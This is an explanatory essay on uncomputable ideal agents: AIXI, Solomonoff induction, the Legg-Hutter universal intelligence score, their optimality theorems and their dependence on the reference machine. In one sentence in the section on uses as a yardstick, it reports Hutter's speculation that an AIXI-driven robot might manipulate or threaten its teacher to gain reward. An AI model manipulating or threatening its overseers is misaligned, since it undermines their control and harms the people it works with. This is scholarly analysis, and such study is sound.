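# Uncomputable ideal agents as yardsticks for real AI systems

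## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

Measuring an agent's general ability, rather than its skill at one task such as chess, requires something to compare it with. Human intelligence tests compare people with each other, so an IQ of 120 shows where a person stands in a population. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that this works badly for machines, because their abilities can differ by many orders of magnitude and their average shifts with each advance in technology. They wanted an absolute scale. One way to get one is to compare every machine with an ideal agent, which is the best agent that mathematics can define. Its designer specifies what it would do with unlimited computation, whether or not any computer could run it.

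The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines the standard theory of planning under uncertainty with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the quantity that AIXI maximises into the Legg-Hutter score, a measure for all agents.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score both use the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In each turn, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that grades the agent's current situation. The environment can be anything that responds in this way, such as a board game, an opponent or a whole physical world. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. In the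 theory, an agent is just its policy, so its internal workings do not matter.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a coin game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads they will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. With biased coins, a player who keeps count can do better than by always guessing 1, by switching to 0 or 2 once the bias becomes clear.

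Legg and Hutter chose to express goals through rewards because rewards presuppose little about the agent. A trainer can use food to teach a dog a trick without explaining it, and a machine under test may not understand language either. Although the agent's goal is always to collect reward, a tester can set different tasks by changing the environment.

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to discount, which means multiplying a reward that lies *i* rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as 0.42, and the agent in effect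 plans about 20 rounds ahead. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Since some tasks need a longer horizon than any fixed γ allows, Legg and Hutter drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Value is then the expected total reward, and how much late rewards count depends on the environment.

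### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

Like the coin player, who does not know the bias at the start, an agent in general does not know which environment it faces. Many hypotheses will fit whatever it has seen so far. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test question: continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a habit that philosophers call Occam's razor. Building that preference into a mathematical agent requires a definition of "simple".

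Solomonoff and Hutter rely on a concept from the theory of computation, the Turing machine. This is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it receives a description of that machine, much as one laptop can run many kinds of software. The description is a program, written as a string of bits, and its length depends on which universal machine it is written for. The machine chosen for measuring length is called the reference machine, and it is in effect the programming language.

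The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of 9s, and a line of about thirty characters in the language C will print it:

`for(i=0;i<1000;i++) printf("9");`

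Three more characters would turn the thousand 9s into a million. The other number is random. A program for it has no pattern to exploit and must contain the digits themselves, so it runs to a little over a thousand characters. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it does not pick out which one.)

Most strings are random. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than n bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits, which makes low complexity rare enough to be informative.

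### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as the task of continuing a very long sequence of symbols, and held that almost every inductive problem fits that mould. One of the models he put forward was Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the hypotheses before any data come in. It then adjusts those probabilities as data arrive, and it predicts by averaging over the hypotheses according to their current weight. The awkward part has always been where the prior should come from. Solomonoff took it from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence. In modern notation, the universal prior probability of a string x is

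M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each further bit halves a program's weight. There is a physical picture behind the formula: if one feeds the reference machine a random program, choosing each bit by the toss of a fair coin, then M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x, with or without something after it. The sum counts each program only up to the point where x has appeared, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

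Hutter and his co-authors often trace the formula to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and the formula's sum includes every program that fits. Occam preferred the simplest explanation, and short programs contribute most of the total.

One step of prediction is easy to follow if we suppose that only three programs exist, with the invented lengths below.

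| Program | Length | Weight | Share before any data | Share after ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 16/21 | 16/17 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 4/21 | none |
| Print ten 0s, then 1s for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1/21 | 1/17 |

All three programs output 0 first. The second symbol, another 0, eliminates the alternating program, and the next eight symbols change nothing because the two remaining programs both output them. Their outputs differ at the eleventh symbol, where their relative weights give 0 a probability of 16/17, about 94%. If the eleventh symbol is 1, only the 14-bit program remains, and the predictor predicts 1s from then on.

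The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, among them "eleven 0s, then 1s" and "twelve 0s, then 1s", so the predictor never becomes completely certain. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the first and last programs of the table and warns that an oddly designed reference machine can make the last one shorter than the first. Neth also explains that some programs print x and then nothing more, so the weights for "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" can add up to less than the weight of x. M is therefore not quite a probability distribution, though it can be rescaled into one.

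Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction that starts from a universal prior over programs. It applies to noisy sources as well as deterministic ones, because a noisy source is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

### AIXI

A predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts, but an agent's actions change what comes next. An agent also needs a way to choose its actions, which prediction alone does not provide.

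Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with an agent that knows the probability of every response the environment could make. To choose an action, the agent lists its possible actions, the possible responses to each, its possible next actions after each response, and so on to the end of its life. It then picks the first action on the branch with the highest expected total reward. Economists and engineers had worked out this theory by the 1950s, and Hutter does not claim it as new. He extended the universal prior to programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, then used it in place of the known probabilities. The resulting agent, AIXI, maximises expected reward under a universal prior over environments.

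Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition on one line. In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the last sum runs over every program q that answers the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ.

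The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost sum covers all the programs that would produce one complete course the agent's life might follow, including the part that has already happened. Each program has a weight that halves with every bit of length. The sum of these weights is multiplied by the reward the agent would collect from now until the end. The calculation then works backwards from the last cycle to the present one, adding over everything the environment might return and, wherever the agent has a move, keeping the action with the largest total. AIXI takes the action that has the largest total at the present cycle. "Argmax" means the action at which the maximum occurs, as opposed to the size of the maximum.

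The AIXI formula has no separate rule for learning or exploration. Every course of life in the sum begins with the agent's real history, so a program that would have produced a different past drops out. Exploration comes from the alternation of "max" and "Σ", which lets each later action depend on what the agent will have seen by then. Suppose that two programs remain, and that in both a left-hand lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A right-hand lever always gives 1 in the first program, which is 11 bits long, and 0 in the second, which is 10 bits long. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the right-hand lever is good with probability 1/3. With one cycle to go, AIXI pulls left, for an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.33. With ten cycles to go, it pulls right, because one trial reveals which program is true and the agent can then stay with the better lever. The expected total is about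 6.3, against 5 for pulling left throughout.

AIXI's formula leaves open the sets of possible actions and observations, the lifetime or discount, and the reference machine. Once these are fixed, the formula determines what AIXI does in every situation, except when actions tie.

Hutter first presented AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In the abstract, he offered "strong arguments" that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and conceded that it could not be computed. His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out the full theory, including a way of ordering agents by intelligence that he had designed to match AIXI's equations.

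### The Legg-Hutter score

From that ordering Legg and Hutter derived their measure. They had collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version reads

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score, π is its policy, and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. The weight falls steeply as complexity grows, so perfect play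 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits adds about a thousandth to the score, and in one of 30 bits about a billionth.

The weights depend on how long a description an environment needs, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter mention a complex environment that is trivially easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weight by complexity because they want the score to favour agents that apply Occam's razor to their hypotheses about the world.

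Legg and Hutter test the definition against intuition by comparing some simple agents. The first acts at random. The second keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. The third remembers the last two rounds, which lets it succeed in an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating its actions. The fourth also looks two rewards ahead, so it will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down, while the others mostly stay at the bottom for a smaller reward. Each agent should score higher than the one before. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below even the second agent, because it excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and fails nearly everywhere else.

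These arguments are about what the agents can exploit, and nobody calculated their scores. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more elaborate agents scores higher, and they leave open whether a human would outscore some machine-learning algorithms.

The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum that equals the reward an agent would expect if someone drew its environment at random, with simpler environments more likely. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expected reward, so it has the highest possible score, provided that agent and score use the same weights. (AIXI's one-line formula weights every program, while the score counts only the shortest program for each environment. Hutter treats the two as interchangeable up to a constant.) Because AIXI's top score follows from its definition, it is not evidence that the weighted sum captures intelligence.

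AIXI also does not perform best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes, and after a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, a player who says yes is shot. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. The policy with the highest score is the one that does best on average over such possibilities, so some less intelligent players will beat it in some environments.

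Neither AIXI nor the Legg-Hutter score is computable. AIXI requires finding every program that fits its history, and the score requires finding the shortest program for every environment. Both searches depend on knowing which of the programs still running will ever produce the right output. Deciding whether a program will finish or run forever is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it.

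Legg and Hutter do not regard the uncomputability of their definition of intelligence as a defect. They compare it with the definition of randomness in mathematics. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, but nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, because someone could then build a perfectly regular sequence that passes. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the definition and look for better tests. The analogy is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that tests for intelligence will match the definition about as well as tests for randomness do, and in 2007 no such tests of intelligence existed to check that assumption.

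### Three uses as a yardstick

Researchers have used these definitions in three different ways. The most modest is as an upper bound. If AIXI has the highest possible score, every real system scores below it. Hutter calls it a "gold standard" at which practical general-purpose programs should aim. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, treats it as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

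The Legg-Hutter score is supposed to rank any two agents by intelligence on a single scale, however differently they were built. For the ranking to help with real systems, the order has to stay the same when people replace the exact sum with an estimate they can compute, and when they change the reference machine.

The boldest use of AIXI is as a model for predicting what very capable future AI systems would do. In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. He guesses that it would probably improve itself, and that it would probably not tamper with its own reward system, since an early death from doing so would reduce its long-term reward. He also says it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Such predictions apply to real machines, which have finite memory and time, only if those machines resemble AIXI in the respects on which the predictions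 depend.

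## In what sense the ideal agent is optimal

Researchers call both Solomonoff induction and AIXI optimal, but the theorems supporting this are much stronger for Solomonoff induction. Its total error has a fixed limit for any source that a program can describe. AIXI has no such limit, and Hutter concedes that no agent that acts on its environment can have one. He and others have therefore proposed weaker notions of optimality for agents. Most of these turned out to be ones that AIXI meets by definition, that every agent meets, or that AIXI fails to meet.

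### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s, and a program μ of K(μ) bits can calculate the probability of each next symbol from the symbols so far. Unlike a predictor that is given μ, Solomonoff induction starts with μ as only one of its hypotheses, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The probability M(x) that it gives to a string x is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x.

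That inequality limits how much more log loss Solomonoff induction can have than the informed predictor. The log loss on a symbol is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it, so a symbol given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and one given probability 1/10 has a loss of 3.3 bits. The losses on a whole sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave the sequence. The total loss of Solomonoff induction is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of the informed predictor, however long the sequence is.

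A standard inequality turns log loss into squared error. At each step, the squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities is at most half the expected extra log loss, once natural logarithms replace logarithms to base 2. The sum over all steps gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

Σ E[(M(0) − μ(0))²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, summed over every symbol the source will ever emit.

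M(0) and μ(0) are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the next symbol being 0, and E is the average over what the source might emit. (Hutter states the bound up to an additive constant that does not depend on the source.)

For a source with a 100-bit program, the extra log loss is at most 100 bits and the total squared error is at most 34.7. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total squared error. So over an infinite sequence, Solomonoff induction's probabilities should be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times, and by 0.5 or more at most about 139 times.

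Hutter derived a similar limit for predictors that have to commit to a guess. If the informed predictor is expected to make L mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) more. With a 100-bit source so noisy that even the informed predictor guesses wrong one time in ten, the informed predictor makes 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 guesses. Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1,800 more, or 1.8 per hundred guesses. In ten million guesses, the limit falls to 0.17 extra mistakes per hundred.

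The bound requires that some program can calculate the source's probabilities, but nobody needs to know that program. This assumption, called realizability, fails for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. The symbols may depend on each other in any way, and the pattern may change over time. The log-loss argument assumes even less, because μ can be any computable predictor instead of the true source. If that predictor's program is a million bits long, Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most about a million bits on any data.

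However, the guarantee comes with no computable deadline. Leike (2016) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that the predictor's remaining uncertainty goes to zero more slowly than any computable function. The error that the guarantee allows also grows with K(μ), whose size depends on the reference machine.

### Why actions break the guarantee

A predictor that guesses the first symbol wrong still sees the same second symbol, but an agent that chooses wrongly at the start may never get another chance. Leike illustrates this with two environments that Hutter devised. In one, action A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and action B to a reward of 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it can learn which environment it is in.

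Regret is how much less reward an agent collects than it would have under the best policy for its environment. After m rounds, an agent that starts with A has no regret in one environment and a regret of m in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. More intelligence doesn't help, since both environments are simple and the agent learns everything about them one round too late.

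Hutter knew of this obstacle when he wrote in 2003, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He meant that no other program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer rounds. He labelled the sentence a claim and set out to find a precise version he could prove.

### Best on average, and unbeaten everywhere

AIXI is by definition Bayes optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Any agent that maximises expected reward under some prior is Bayes optimal for that prior, even if its beliefs are absurd.

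Hutter also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal. This means that if we subtract any rival's value from AIXI's in each environment and add up the differences, weighted by the prior, the total is never negative. Leike shows that this is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, which is in turn equivalent to Bayes optimality. The three properties therefore give only one reason to admire AIXI, and that reason depends entirely on the prior. Under a suitably contrived prior, which researchers call a dogmatic prior, AIXI will imitate almost any policy.

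Ordinary Pareto optimality, unlike balanced Pareto optimality, uses no weights, so it seemed to avoid that dependence. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this condition. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy meets it when the comparison covers all computable environments.

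Their proof constructs what they call "buddy environments". Suppose that a rival does at least as well as some policy everywhere and better somewhere. The two must differ, so there is a shortest history after which they choose different actions. The buddy environment replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 in every later round if the next action is the original policy's, and 0 otherwise. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. The environment is computable even if neither policy is, because a program only needs to store one finite history and one action.

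The man with the twenty $10 notes in Legg and Hutter's example is a buddy of this kind to the player who misses the pattern. An agent that repeats a single action forever also has buddies, so it is as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Restricting the comparison to somewhat simpler environments does not change this, since a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states.

### Learning only about the path taken

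Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI inherits the optimality guarantees of Solomonoff induction, but this holds only for the consequences of its own behaviour. In any computable environment, as AIXI gains experience, the reward it expects from its policy converges to the reward the policy actually earns, a property called on-policy convergence. If AIXI always pulls the left-hand of two levers, it will learn all there is to know about that lever but may stay wrong about the right-hand one for ever.

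Hutter hoped that under the right conditions the agent would see enough of its environment to learn to act well. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them. Hutter proved that if a class has a self-optimising policy, then a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class is self-optimising too. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because the convergence has to hold on the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always return to earlier states, provided that it plans further ahead as time passes. It does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because that class contains the pair of environments in which the first action decides everything, so no policy is self-optimising there.

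Asymptotic optimality is a less demanding notion because it does not count the agent's past mistakes against it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap so far shrinks to zero. Suppose one lever pays off with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse lever in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever, because those rounds become a negligible share of the total. A strongly optimal agent must become less and less likely to pull the worse lever.

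Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His result covers any agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior, and it holds for every choice of reference machine.

Leike gives a short version of the proof. An agent can press a button for a reward of 0.5 or enter a corridor that gives no reward. The corridor is so long that by the time the agent returns to the button, it has missed nearly all the reward it cares about. Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. The true value of its policy at the start of each walk is close to zero, and by on-policy convergence AIXI would come to expect close to zero as well. But it has never seen anything that contradicts the true description of the environment, in which pressing the button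 is worth 0.5. It must therefore value the best policy at no less than 0.5 times the weight it gives that description, which is a fixed amount above zero. AIXI always follows the policy it values most, so it must eventually stop entering the corridor.

A second environment is identical up to that round, but from then on the corridor door opens onto a room that gives a reward of 1 every round. AIXI's experiences are the same in both environments, so its behaviour is too. It keeps pressing the button for 0.5 and forever gets 0.5 less per round than it would in the room. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

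AIXI makes no mistake by its own standard here, because under its prior, further exploration is expected to lose more reward than it gains. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which leaves the agent too little time to explore before it has to start collecting rewards. An agent can therefore be the best possible on average and still be stuck at half the available reward in a particular world.

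### Adding exploration

The usual fix is to make the agent explore more than it would under its prior alone. Tor Lattimore proposed an agent called BayesExp in 2013, and Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) added an agent called Inq. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced the latest, AIQI.

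| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a full planning horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold; otherwise acts like AIXI | The average gap shrinks to zero | The planning horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a full horizon as if it were true, then picks again | The expected gap shrinks to zero | None on discounting |
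| Inq | Seeks information with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | The gap itself shrinks to zero | Geometric discounting (γ^i) or similar |
| AIQI | Takes a random action at a small fixed rate | The gap eventually stays within any margin chosen in advance | Its hypotheses include the true prospects of its own policy |

Thompson sampling works because the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent picks it from time to time and then acts well. When the agent picks a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, it tries to get that reward, fails to find it, and lowers the hypothesis's weight.

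Unlike the others, AIQI builds no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Most reinforcement learning in practice also works without a model, so Kim and Lee's proof weakens the assumption that a system must be built like AIXI to approach ideal performance.

The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. One of Leike's examples, with numbers filled in, has a lever that gives a reward of 0.99 and 1,000 others, of which one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. With a discount of γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal choice is to pull the first lever forever and forgo 0.01 per round. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one. Even if it pulls each of them only once, it needs some 50,000 rounds to make up the lost reward.

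Real systems cannot achieve asymptotic optimality either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no computable agent has it in all computable environments, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that randomising does not help with the strong version. Asymptotic optimality also concerns only the limit, so an agent can have it despite doing nothing useful for its first billion rounds, and an evaluator could not observe it.

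### The problem of traps

An asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as possible from its current situation. If it has fallen into a trap where every action gives no reward, all actions are equally good, so whatever it does is optimal. An agent that destroys itself in the first round therefore meets the strong definition of asymptotic optimality, as the definition's inventors acknowledge.

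The agents that satisfy the definition also tend to end up in traps. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It has to take them because they might lead to something valuable, and an agent that never tries them will miss it in the environments where they do.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) turns this objection into a theorem. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, because an option that was bad before may have become good. Any event that it has repeated opportunities to cause will eventually happen. If the event is the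 agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or reaches a state in which it no longer has any real opportunity to do so, which the paper calls incapacitation.

Much of the field avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. Leike proves that, under an assumption of this kind and with suitable discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling per round shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption dangerous for real-world systems, because some real mistakes are permanent. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions for it. Mentee asks for help less and less often, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is far weaker than optimality, but more useful wherever a competent mentor exists.

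### What the upper bound can tell an evaluator

Leike concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the prior. AIXI still has the highest Legg-Hutter score, but only by definition. The survey in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents because its hypotheses cover arguably the most general environments. That breadth does not show how well AIXI performs.

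Leike proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the top score, so it is a tight upper bound for them. One way is to store a table of what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, with k large enough that discounting makes later rounds negligible. Such a table would be impractically large, though, and someone would have to know what AIXI would do to fill it in.

An evaluator can use the bound to catch errors, because an exact calculation that puts a system above AIXI on the same weights must be wrong. The bound does not limit results on any particular test, since buddy environments guarantee that any policy that ever acts differently from AIXI does better than AIXI in some environment. The bound also does not show how far a system falls below AIXI, because nobody can calculate AIXI's score exactly. AIXI would be optimal whether it was far ahead of the best existing systems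 or only slightly ahead.

Predictors are easier to evaluate against an ideal than agents are. The log-loss bound limits, in bits, how far Solomonoff induction can fall behind any computable predictor on any data. The ideal agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as every other agent only on a weighted average over environments, and the result depends on the choice of weights.

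## How the choice of reference machine changes scores and rankings

Changing the reference machine changes the lengths of programs, and therefore the weights of the environments in the Legg-Hutter score. On a badly chosen machine, AIXI can do nearly as badly as an agent that tries to fail. Theorists often treat the choice as harmless because a theorem limits how much program lengths can change. That limit means the choice matters little for Solomonoff induction, at least on long sequences, but it guarantees almost nothing about how agents rank.

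### The invariance theorem

Suppose that U and V are two universal machines. Since V can imitate any machine, it can run an interpreter for U, which is a program that reads a U program and carries it out. If the interpreter is 300 bits long, then V needs at most 1,300 bits for anything that U produces from 1,000 bits. A second interpreter, for V on U, limits the difference in the other direction. It follows that

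|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x,

where c, the invariance constant, is no larger than the longer of the two interpreters. This is the invariance theorem, and it is useful because c does not depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python: a single number limits the difference between the two languages for every string there is. For a string whose shortest program runs to a billion bits, a few thousand bits either way hardly matter.

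The same notes point out that the theorem does not hold for some universal machines. It holds only for those on which an interpreter adds a fixed number of bits. A machine could instead require each program to be written as a row of 1s whose length encodes the real program. It could still run every program, but a 20-bit program might need a million 1s.

Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. However, even a constant that is small compared with a billion-bit string can exceed the length of a ten-bit description of an environment, and simple environments carry most of the weight in their score.

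### What the theorem guarantees for a ranking

If an environment's complexity changes by at most c bits, its weight 2^(−K) changes by a factor of at most 2^c. The score is a weighted sum, so it obeys the same limit:

2^(−c) · Υ_U(π) ≤ Υ_V(π) ≤ 2^c · Υ_U(π).

With c = 10, an agent that scores 0.3 on U could score anything from 0.0003 up to the maximum on V.

In the worst case for a ranking, the new machine divides the leader's score by 2^c and multiplies the other agent's score by 2^c. The theorem therefore guarantees that two agents keep their order only if one score is more than 2^(2c) times the other. With c = 10, that is about a million times.

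No agent can lead by that much if a simple enough environment always gives full reward. Leike and Hutter call such an environment heaven. If its shortest program on U is h bits long, every agent scores at least 2^(−h), even one that acts at random. Since no score exceeds 1, no agent can score more than 2^h times as much as another. The guarantee can therefore apply only if 2c is less than h, so the constant must be less than half the length of heaven's program. That program only has to output the same reward forever, whereas an interpreter has to handle every instruction of a programming language. For most pairs of machines, then, the guarantee applies to no agents.

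The theorem guarantees even less under a convention Leike and Hutter mention that chooses symmetric weights to give the random agent a score of exactly 1/2. No agent can then score more than twice the random agent's score. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that even AIXI beats random behaviour on another machine, unless the two machines agree on the length of every shortest program.

### A worked reversal

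An empty guarantee doesn't show that rankings change, but it is easy to construct a case where they do. Suppose that environment A has a complexity of 3 bits on the first machine and 6 bits on the second, and that environment B has the reverse. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and a 6-bit environment has a weight of 1/64.

| | Value in A | Value in B | Contribution to score, first machine | Contribution to score, second machine |
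|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.108 |

On the first machine, agent 1 scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116 from the two environments, and agent 2 scores 0.075. On the second machine, agent 1 scores 0.039 and agent 2 scores 0.108. If the agents do equally well in all other environments, their overall ranking reverses too, although neither agent has changed.

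A difference of one bit in the length of one program, rather than three, can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Agent 1 scores 0.4 more than its rival in A and 0.6 less in B, so it leads whenever A has more than 1.5 times the weight of B. Agent 1 is therefore ahead if A is one bit simpler than B, which gives A twice the weight, but agent 2 is ahead if A and B are equally complex.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, and they thought the order of their own example agents would not depend much on which natural machine was chosen. This is plausible for those examples, because each agent in the series can exploit nearly every pattern that the one before it can. But the same reasoning does not apply to Agents 1 and 2, which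 have different strengths, as two separately designed AI systems usually do.

### A machine for any favourite environment

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how far a deliberate choice of machine can go. He takes an ordinary universal machine and any environment μ, and builds a new machine with three rules:

- The one-bit program "1" runs μ.
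- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows on the ordinary machine.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with n + 1 extra bits. But μ now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 2^(−n). An agent's score is half its value in μ plus a contribution from the other environments, which is less than a thousandth if n = 10.

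If μ is the game of chess, with a reward for winning, Deep Blue scores close to 0.5. The simple learning agents that Legg and Hutter ranked above it score close to 0, because they lose at chess and other environments add almost nothing to the score.

Combining Hibbard's construction with the buddy environments from Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality gives a more general result. If two agents ever act differently after a history that both can reach, the first does better in some environment and the second does better in another. An evaluator can make either environment dominate the score by choosing n large enough that the other environments don't affect the ranking. The first agent therefore scores higher under some universal machine and the second scores higher under another, no matter how foolish one of them looks.

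Hibbard observes that, even on an ordinary machine, a finite number of the infinitely many environments always determines all but a tiny fraction of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) suggests environments of up to 100 bits as an illustration, though the cut-off depends on the machine. Under the theorem, a change of machine with a constant of 100 bits could move many environments into or out of that group.

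A measure has to give some environments more weight than others to distinguish between agents. Hibbard gave equal weight to all finite environments that have the same number of states and never return to an earlier state, and proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Learning from experience does not help across such a collection, because every continuation of the past is as common as every other.

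### The indifference prior

Hibbard changed the reference machine that defines the score. Leike and Hutter changed both that machine and the one AIXI uses, and found that a bad choice can ruin the agent's behaviour as well as its ranking.

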